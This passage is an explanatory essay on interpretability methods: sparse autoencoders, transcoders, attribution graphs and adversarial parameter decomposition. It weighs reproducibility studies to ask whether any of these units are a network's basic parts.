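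When researchers ran GPT-4 with that same dictionary's reconstruction in place of the original activations, its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% with an SAE trained on data for one task and by 40% with one trained on general text. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of what the reconstruction misses, so the missing part isn't just noise, and the dictionary leaves out some of the structure in the activations.

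A larger dictionary reduces the error, but with enough latents the method could assign one to every training example, which would explain nothing. The penalty also favours some odd latents. Suppose that "begins with *e*" and "elephant" have decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. To represent the word "elephant", an SAE can activate both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent of length 1 that points along their sum can reach the same point at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "begins with *e*" latent can then stay inactive on "elephant", so its correct label would be "begins with *e*, except elephant". Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Together with *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows, it suggests that increasing sparsity beyond some point does not make latents more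 interpretable.

The latents also depend on the text the SAE was trained on. SAEs trained on chat transcripts have good latents for refusing a harmful request, which SAEs trained on ordinary text tend to lack. As Sharkey and colleagues remark, this is unwelcome in a method people had hoped would identify the fundamental units of computation.

The main reason for the next change was that even a perfect SAE describes only the state of a layer, and a list of states doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next.

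### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers of neurons called MLPs, short for multilayer perceptrons. Each layer reads a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. A transcoder has the same two-part design as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output *y* from the MLP's input *x*. Its prediction is

*ŷ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

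and training minimises

‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ)

with the *z*ᵢ computed from *x* as before. The formula differs from the SAE's only in having *y* where the SAE has *x*, but this changes what the units claim to describe. Each latent is now a simple rule of the form "if the input points along *e*ᵢ, add this much of *d*ᵢ". A realist about transcoder latents holds that the MLP's computation really is, at least approximately, a sum of such rules.

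Each latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for each later MLP output it helps predict, so a single latent can represent something the network builds up over several layers. The training loss is the sum of the prediction errors for all the layers.

Transcoders make it easy to trace influence. A latent *i* adds *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ to the residual stream, and a later latent *j* at the same position in the text reads the stream along *e*ⱼ. If we ignore normalisation, *i* contributes *z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ) directly to *j*. The inner product is the same for every input, so it acts as a fixed connection, while *z*ᵢ measures how strongly the current input uses it. An *attribution graph* shows the largest of these contributions for one prompt, from the input words to the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in *On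 the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin".

An attribution graph records how much one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so it is not a working model of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that you cannot compute the network's output from the graph alone.

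Their more basic objection is that a transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and may use a different non-linear rule, so it can learn to compute things in ways the original could not. They tested this on a small language model by replacing all four of its MLPs with transcoders at once. Some of these transcoders were trained on *clean* inputs, meaning the activations of the original model. Others were trained on *altered* inputs, which already contained the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. They measured how much the replacement increased the model's loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the actual next word. The original model's loss was 2.71.

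| Inputs during training | Inputs during the test | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.18 at best |
| Clean | Altered | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.32 at best |
| Altered | Clean | 1.6 to 2.2 |

If each transcoder had learned what its MLP does, the choice of test should hardly have mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders trained on altered inputs had learned to compensate for one another's errors. But they trained all the transcoders in this test to preserve the model's final output, whereas researchers normally train each one to match the output of its own layer. The result is therefore less damaging to ordinary transcoders than it looks from the numbers.

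Researchers had also struggled to extend transcoders, which replace MLPs, to computations that a model spreads over several attention heads.

### From activations to weights

Parameter decomposition tries to divide up a network's weights directly, since they already contain the whole mechanism. If a network has a million weights, they can be treated as a single vector with a million entries. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components must add up to the original. But infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum, so the first method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which Dan Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, added two more requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple.

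*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes how the earlier method met the requirements. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate each component's importance, summed the *k* most important components, and ran the network with that sum in place of its weights. Training pushed the output of this run towards the original network's output, while a penalty kept the components' matrices close to low rank.

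They also explain why the method could not scale to larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the entire network. A user has to choose *k*, the number of components a typical input needs, before knowing anything about the network's mechanisms. The method also worked only in a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic version replaced all three ingredients. It splits each weight matrix into small pieces, learns how important each piece is for each input, and tests these estimates by randomly weakening the pieces it considers unimportant. It recovered the mechanisms of *toy models*, tiny networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, including in cases where the older method had failed. Toy models are the only setting where a decomposition can be compared with a right answer, but they are designed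 to have separable mechanisms, so success with them can't show that a language model has separable mechanisms too.

### VPD step by step

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues adapted the stochastic method to work on an entire small language model. They call the new method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

**Split the weights.** VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of *subcomponents* and a remainder Δ:

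*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term *uv*ᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix, the simplest kind. Applied to an input *x*, it gives (*v* · *x*)*u*, which is *u* scaled by how far the input points along *v*. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder makes the sum exact, and a penalty on the squares of its entries keeps it small. Subcomponents from different matrices can be clustered into full parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed this, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

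A second neural network uses the model's activations on a text to estimate each subcomponent's *causal importance* *g*, between 0 and 1, at every position. A value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary there, and 0 means removing it should make no difference.

**Weaken the rest.** VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0 can end up with any strength from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.4 can end up anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The remainder always counts as unimportant. VPD then runs the model with these altered weights and compares the result with the original output. The comparison uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

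Part of the training sets the weakening with random values of *r*, and the other part uses an adversary that adjusts *r* by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible. The adversary is necessary because a random sample will probably miss the worst cases. Without it, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained decompositions in which some choice of *r* made the model perform worse than random.

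The method could pass every test described so far by giving all subcomponents an importance of 1, since nothing would then be weakened. A penalty on the sum of *g*ᵖ, where *g* is each subcomponent's importance, prevents this. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, and when *p* is small, the sum is close to the number of subcomponents in use.

A further penalty breaks up subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent whose *g*ᵖ values sum to *s* over a batch of text, this penalty is *s* log₂(1 + *s*). Suppose one subcomponent is fully important at 500 positions, and we could divide it into two that are each fully important at 250. The basic penalty would stay the same, because the total number of uses is still 500. The further penalty would fall from about 4,484 to about 3,986 (before division by the number of positions), which favours the split.

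An invented example shows what the weakening is for. Suppose a weight matrix leaves every vector in a plane unchanged, and the data are three unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The obvious decomposition has one subcomponent that copies the horizontal part of the input and another that copies the vertical part. The vector at 45 degrees needs both, so the average number in use per data point is 4/3. An alternative decomposition has three subcomponents, each copying the part of the input that lies along a different data point. This is just a lookup table, but it looks like an improvement because each data point needs only its own subcomponent.

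The lookup table gives the wrong output when its unused subcomponents stay on. If only the subcomponent for the input (1, 0) is on, the output is correctly (1, 0). If the 45-degree subcomponent is also at full strength, the output becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. In the obvious decomposition, the vertical subcomponent contributes nothing to the output for this input, whatever its strength. VPD requires *any* combination of unimportant subcomponents to be removable, which rules out many decompositions that would pass if it only removed all of them together.

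### How well VPD works

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting the tables that convert words to vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2%, at any one position.

With all subcomponents at full strength and no remainder, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original 2.71. Randomly weakening subcomponents raised it to 2.84. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, the loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The comparable figure for the GPT-4 dictionary was 10%, but that was for replacing one layer, whereas VPD replaced all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such comparisons assume both models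 were trained with similar efficiency.

The adversary exposes the method's main weakness. The table shows how far the model's output moved from the original as the adversary got more steps to search for a harmful combination.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,277 items in the vocabulary would diverge from the original by at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the altered model was therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary could weaken subcomponents only to the extent that VPD had rated them unimportant.

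Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is too much to require. In superposition, unused mechanisms produce a little interference that mostly cancels. An adversary with complete freedom could remove every source of negative interference and keep every positive one, which would wreck the output even if the decomposition were correct. They therefore make the adversary use the same *r* for all the texts in a test batch. They admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until someone does, "the model does not need these pieces" is a claim about ordinary ways of removing them, and anyone who relies on it should say which ways they mean.

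VPD was most successful where transcoders had struggled. In the model's second layer, attention to the preceding few words comes largely from one pair of subcomponents, which acts through several attention heads at once. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one member of the pair, attention to recent words fell sharply, while removing most other subcomponents of the same matrix had very little effect. They also rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, and they describe the edit as a cherry-picked example.

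The comparison with transcoders is mixed. For the same number of active units, VPD had a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, however the units were counted. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained, like VPD, to preserve the final output. With 16 active latents per layer, a transcoder trained this way and tested on clean inputs, which it had also been trained on, increased the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test, while the transcoders' increase could be ten times larger in a test they had not been trained for. Someone who knows exactly how a replacement will be used might prefer the transcoder.

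A realist about VPD could start from Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that components satisfying all their requirements are "strong candidates for the network's 'ground truth' mechanisms". They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models, and elsewhere they allow that a network may have many equally good decompositions. They also argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions than its rivals, because its pieces always combine into weights that the original architecture could have had.

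The subcomponents belong to the model, but this is less clearly true of the importance values, which describe when the model uses each subcomponent. A separate trained network produces these values. The dimensions given imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. It also takes the entire text as input, including words after the position it is scoring, which the model cannot use at that position.

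### Back towards activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have already proposed a successor in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They think the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right, so they use activations to narrow the choice. Their method trains a set of rank-one weight pieces together with an SAE on the residual stream. Piece *c* is on exactly when latent *c* is active, so the method doesn't need a separate importance network. The latents are trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and the active pieces are trained to reproduce the output of the weight matrix.

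They compared this method with VPD on one weight matrix from each of three models. In the *intruder test*, a language model is given four passages on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

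On the two larger models, VPD's units were no easier to interpret than random groups of passages. This suggests that VPD may not scale well, but Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, and it is sensitive to its settings. They also applied it to one matrix at a time, whereas its inventors had decomposed an entire network. The new method also gives up the condition that defined parameter decomposition a year earlier, since its training objective does not require the pieces to sum to the original weights.

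Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme. Without its constants, a transcoder latent adds ReLU(*e* · *x*) times *d* to the output. A rank-one piece *de*ᵀ that is on only when *e* · *x* is positive adds the same vector. On this view, the move from transcoder latents to parameter components changed how researchers train and test the units more than what the units are. If so, this change gives the pessimistic induction little support.

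Cao and colleagues' largest experiment covered all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and revisited a well-known circuit from 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". The original researchers explained this by the roles of particular attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. Cao's team found weight pieces that fit these roles, and when they removed two pieces from one of the suppressing heads, its characteristic attention pattern largely disappeared. An explanation in terms of heads can therefore be restated in terms of weights. But Cao's team knew from the earlier work which heads to examine, so the experiment doesn't show that someone starting with the weights would have found the same circuit.

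The table sets out the five units with the aim, the main success and the main difficulty of each.

| Unit | Training target | Success claimed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | None, since it comes with the network | Circuits in image classifiers, such as a car detector built from windows and wheels | Many neurons respond to unrelated things |
| Direction | Greatest variance, or best prediction of a label | An explanation of modular addition; successful probes and steering | Variance methods find no more directions than dimensions, and probes need a concept chosen in advance |
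| SAE latent | Rebuild an activation from a few latents | Millions of latents, many of them easy to describe | Reconstructions lose performance and describe states, not computations |
| Transcoder latent | Predict the output of one or more layers from a few latents | Attribution graphs that trace a single answer | The replacement computes differently from the original layer, and attention is hard to include |
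| Parameter component | Sum to the weights, and preserve the output when unimportant pieces are weakened in any combination | A decomposition of a whole small language model, including attention | Robust only to a weak adversary, and near chance on larger models in a rival group's tests |

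## Do individual units survive a change of method?

The history of the five units suggests a pessimistic induction like the one about physics. Nobody seems to have published it in explicit form, so these premises are a reconstruction:

1. Neurons, directions, SAE latents and transcoder latents each helped researchers to explain networks, and some researchers took them for a network's basic parts.
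2. Researchers later found out that they are not the basic parts.
3. The case for parameter components is no better than the case for the earlier units was in its day.

If all three are true, parameter components are probably not the basic parts either. The successes already described are enough to support the first premise. The other two need more evidence and a definition of "basic part". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller units).

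Most of the relevant experiments vary the random seed or dictionary size of an SAE rather than the method. They still bear on the induction, because these changes are smaller than a change of method. If a latent disappears when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed, we should not expect to find it in a decomposition that rests on different assumptions.

### Matching the latents of two runs

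An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 of one run has nothing to do with latent 12 of another. To compare two runs, researchers usually take the decoder vector of every latent in each run and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then have to decide which latents belong together. Here is an invented example with three latents in each run:

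| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The simplest procedure pairs each latent in run A with its nearest neighbour in run B. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B3, and the average similarity is 0.88. But this average doesn't show that run A has two latents where run B has one, or that no latent in run A resembles B2.

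A *one-to-one assignment* uses every latent exactly once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average similarity of 0.68. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing efficiently even with thousands of latents, when there are too many possible pairings to try them all.

Some researchers also count the pairs that pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents recur, or 67%. The same two runs can therefore score 0.88, 0.68 or 67%, so figures from different procedures are not comparable.

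### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs used the same 8 billion training tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

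By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Matching latents by nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same fraction. The threshold separated two distinct groups of latents, those with close matches and those whose assigned partners bore little resemblance to them.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

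Many of the unmatched latents had clear descriptions, which suggests that they are not all noise, though on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was good at predicting which passages would activate it. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so a catalogue of that run would not have included it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

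Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small, 94% of the latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose think these earlier SAEs agreed more because they were smaller and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest latent values. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which counts against the hope that larger dictionaries would converge on the true list of features.

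### Can better training remove the disagreement?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the pessimism is premature. They measure consistency by the average similarity under the best one-to-one assignment. If **a**ᵢ is a decoder vector in one run and **a′**ₘ₍ᵢ₎ is its assigned partner in the other, the score for *n* latents is

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a′**ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

where *m* is the assignment that makes the sum largest. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, and TopK SAEs scored about 0.80.

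This result contradicts Paulo and Belrose's less than it seems to. The score of 0.80 is an average similarity across pairs of latents, not the share of latents that recurred. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45. In Song and colleagues' data, about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which is a looser standard than 0.7 on both encoder and decoder. Their dictionaries were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and described a different part of the model. They also tried a range of training settings for each type of SAE and kept the ones with the highest consistency score. So 0.80 shows what is possible when tuning for consistency, and an SAE tuned for another purpose may well score lower.

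The two papers disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent. In Song and colleagues' experiments, ReLU SAEs had more latents that were almost never active, which lowered their average consistency. Choosing the best settings separately for each type may have changed the order, but neither paper settles this.

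Song and colleagues make a stronger case that the differences between runs are concentrated in rare latents. In their TopK SAEs, latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. They also had a language model describe matched latents and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a vector similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Latents with similar directions in two runs therefore tend to represent the same feature.

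In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in a new run, across several models, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of the text. However, different runs could divide the same low-dimensional region of activation space in different ways, so the unstable latents were not simply failures.

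Disagreement between runs is hard to interpret because two runs can disagree even when they recover nearly all the real features. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. The comparison with the true features needs only 80 good latents, whereas the comparison between runs includes all 160, and the spare ones can differ from one run to the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

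Given this, the realist could reply to Paulo and Belrose that each run may find the true features and add some spurious latents. But outside artificial data, nobody knows how many true features there are, so nobody can check whether the shared latents are the true ones. A realist who gives this reply also gives up the claim that a trained dictionary, taken as a whole, lists the network's parts.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

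Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call *stitching*. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE includes it twice.

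Similarity predicted fairly well which of these would happen, so the researchers used a threshold of 0.7 to classify latents as novel or redundant. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. When they repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4 after looking at the data, so what counted as "the same latent" was partly their choice.

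Unsurprisingly, 768 latents are not enough. A realist could suggest training a larger dictionary, but larger dictionaries are less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for every combination, so that only one is active per input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the six describe the variation more simply.

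To see whether real SAEs do something similar, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 latents to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder vectors. The vector for Albert Einstein was split into latents for science, famous people, astronomy and German, among others. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that made up an original latent, a language model picked the original out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

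This is good evidence that the vectors in a large dictionary share components, and those components resembled the latents of a smaller SAE. It is weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another remained unexplained. Some of the components also look more like associations than constituents, such as words that begin with a capital E for Einstein and Californian cities for the Android operating system.

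A latent's boundaries can also change with the dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letters of words in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They trained classifiers that could use only *k* latents and measured their F1 score, which is high when a classifier finds most of the right words with few false alarms. In one example, adding a second latent raised the score considerably for L, because the SAE had split that letter between at least two latents. It hardly helped for N, where one latent was enough. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption, as with "elephant" and "begins with *e*", was more common in SAEs that were sparser or wider.

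Absorption is a problem for catalogues because a label like "begins with *e*" may have different exceptions in each dictionary, and a researcher who compares only directions might not notice the difference. The risk seems small for close matches, since Leask and colleagues found that latents with similar directions are usually active on similar inputs.

Some splitting may be unavoidable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when an SAE latent can pick it out exactly. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can do this only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. For example, if a cluster of points in a plane lies inside a ring of other points, one straight line can't isolate it, and at least three are needed. For such a concept,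 the assumption of one latent per feature is false no matter how well the training goes.

### Are parameter components more stable?

The induction might be weakest in its premise that the newest unit is no better supported than its predecessors. Training rewards an SAE or transcoder for splitting features until it uses every latent it has, whereas VPD's weakening test is meant to remove that reward. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by running VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the capacity of their main decomposition. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive (active at least once per million tokens), and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different definition of "alive".) By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

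This is the best evidence in the literature that a decomposition can stop growing once there is nothing left to find. A realist would expect this pattern from a network with a fixed set of mechanisms. But decompositions with the same number of parts can still divide the network differently.

Bushnaq and colleagues matched units between models of different sizes by comparing their output vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. Of the latents in the small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had split them. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% from the half-size run to the fourfold run. Much of that difference arises because VPD's units had low similarity across models in general and so rarely had even one match, rather than because they split less often.

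The comparison between random seeds supports the same conclusion. For each unit in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar unit in the other and averaged these similarities. This nearest-neighbour procedure uses no threshold or one-to-one assignment, so the results are not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The table gives results for a subcomponent's input and output vectors, both separately and together.

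| What they compared between seeds | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder latents, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained to match layer outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD input vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD output vectors | 0.48 |
| Transcoder latents, trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained to preserve the final output | 0.35 |
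| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD input or output vectors before training | 0.13 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

The score for whole subcomponents understates how well they match, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output vectors. A pair that matches at 0.5 on both sides scores only 0.25. All of the trained scores are also well above the untrained ones, so VPD clearly finds something that recurs. But ordinary transcoders matched each other far more closely than VPD runs did.

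In the two rows for ordinary transcoder latents, agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's, when the latents were trained to preserve the model's final output instead of each layer's output. Reproducibility therefore depends at least as much on the training target as on the type of unit. Agreement may have fallen because many different layer outputs can lead to nearly the same final output, so preserving only the final output leaves the units more freedom to vary.

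Bushnaq and colleagues do not think that low agreement disqualifies VPD. They care more about whether a decomposition is faithful to the mechanism, and they suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions. Putting faithfulness first is fair, since runs can agree on a mistake. But the possibility of many faithful decompositions gives a realist little support, because if two of them have different parts, we can't tell from faithfulness alone which parts are basic. On the evidence so far, parameter components are no more unique than the units they are supposed to replace. Their advantage, if any, is that they stay closer to the original network's computation.

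### Did anyone refute the earlier units?

The remaining premise, that researchers found the earlier units not to be basic, implies that the history of interpretability is a series of rejections. But interpretability researchers can accept several of their units at once, whereas people who accept special relativity don't also believe in Fresnel's elastic solid. Every unit after the neuron involves directions, either as the decoder vectors of latents or as the vectors that subcomponents read and write. SAE latents describe states and transcoder latents describe computations, so accepting one doesn't require rejecting the other.

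People also kept using the older methods. Gerasimov and colleagues published a study of SAEs two months after VPD appeared. Leask and colleagues argue that SAE latents are not canonical, but they still recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is how people would normally treat a set of tools rather than a refuted theory.

Some researchers are again defending neurons as units of explanation. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, argue that circuits are sparser in the neuron basis than people had thought, so a manageable number of neurons would often be enough to explain a behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cammarata argued in 2026 that neurons which look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. On that view, the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars may have been detecting one pattern for which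 we have no word. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary we use to describe it.

If these arguments are right, the first rejection in the series was at least premature. But if any set of inputs counts as a concept, as it does on Zhang and colleagues' definition, then every neuron detects exactly one concept, and we learn nothing about the network by saying so. A defender of neurons has to show that later layers treat the cats and the cars alike. Sparse circuits are better evidence, but each neuron in a small circuit could still have several functions.

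In research on networks that do modular addition, the units also survived but the account of how they work together changed, which is the opposite of Worrall's pattern. Later analysts kept the finding that the network turns numbers into angles, but they described its MLP as combining those angles by approximating an integral rather than by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the earlier account.

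The claims researchers have given up are mostly about the units' status. They no longer think that neurons are the best place to look, or that a single SAE lists all the features. The evidence against special status is strongest for SAE latents, because repeated training runs produce different sets of them and no dictionary of any size has proved both complete and atomic. It is weaker for transcoders, because the most damaging test used an unusual training target and ordinary transcoders are the most reproducible units in the table above.

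### Is there a list of parts to find?

More radically, some interpretability researchers question whether features are the primitives of a network's computation. A program can contain a variable that counts how many times a loop has run, which matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had a similar variable, we would score it as uninterpretable if we judged units by whether the passages that activate them share a theme. Even finding a latent with a clear theme, such as Arabic text, may explain little of the computation, since we would still want to know how the network recognises Arabic.

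The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule without containing any representation of it. Suppose a chess program chooses a move by consulting an internal picture of the board. Some part of the program must still use the picture to choose a move, and if that step needed another picture, the explanation would never end. At some point the machinery must produce the right behavior without consulting a representation. Much of a language model's knowledge could work this way, and researchers searching for the unit that represents each piece of it would then be looking for units that don't exist.

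A more moderate view treats many features as cases. Suppose a network sorts red and blue cubes and eggs. We could describe it using two properties (colour and shape), four kinds of object, or a separate entry for each picture it has seen. All three descriptions can predict its behaviour on the pictures we have. Even if the network computes with two properties, the four kinds are useful to a tester, who can check each one in turn. Outside toy models, researchers have rarely been able to show which description matches the computation.

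These arguments strengthen the induction by giving a reason why the earlier units failed that would also apply to the next one. But they show only that a network *could* work without explicit parts. Steering a network or editing its individual subcomponents sometimes has the predicted effects, which would be hard to explain if the units had nothing to do with how the network computes.

### How much can five methods show?

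Even if every earlier unit had failed, there would be few cases to generalize from. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how likely the next unit would be to fail. If we start with no idea of how often proposed units fail, and all *n* so far have failed, the rule puts that probability at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four failures give 5/6, or 83%. If one of the four was in fact acceptable, the probability drops to 4/6, or 67%.

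The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but these share researchers and assumptions. Chris Olah co-wrote major papers on neurons, SAEs and cross-layer transcoders. Neel Nanda worked on the directions in modular addition, on transcoders and on Leask and colleagues' critique of SAEs. Lee Sharkey co-wrote an early SAE paper, the same critique and the VPD paper. The groups mostly look for rarely active units and judge them by whether people or language models can describe what activates them. If those standards are mistaken, the failures have a common cause, and four failures may be little stronger evidence than one, for which the rule gives 67%. The rule's starting assumption is also arbitrary, which is a smaller version of the base-rate objection.

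The induction over units is therefore weak, although its premise about success holds. The premise about rejection holds only if "not the basic parts" means "not a unique, complete and atomic list", and even then it applies mainly to SAE latents. The premise that parameter components are no better supported holds for reproducibility, but whether it holds for faithfulness is still open.

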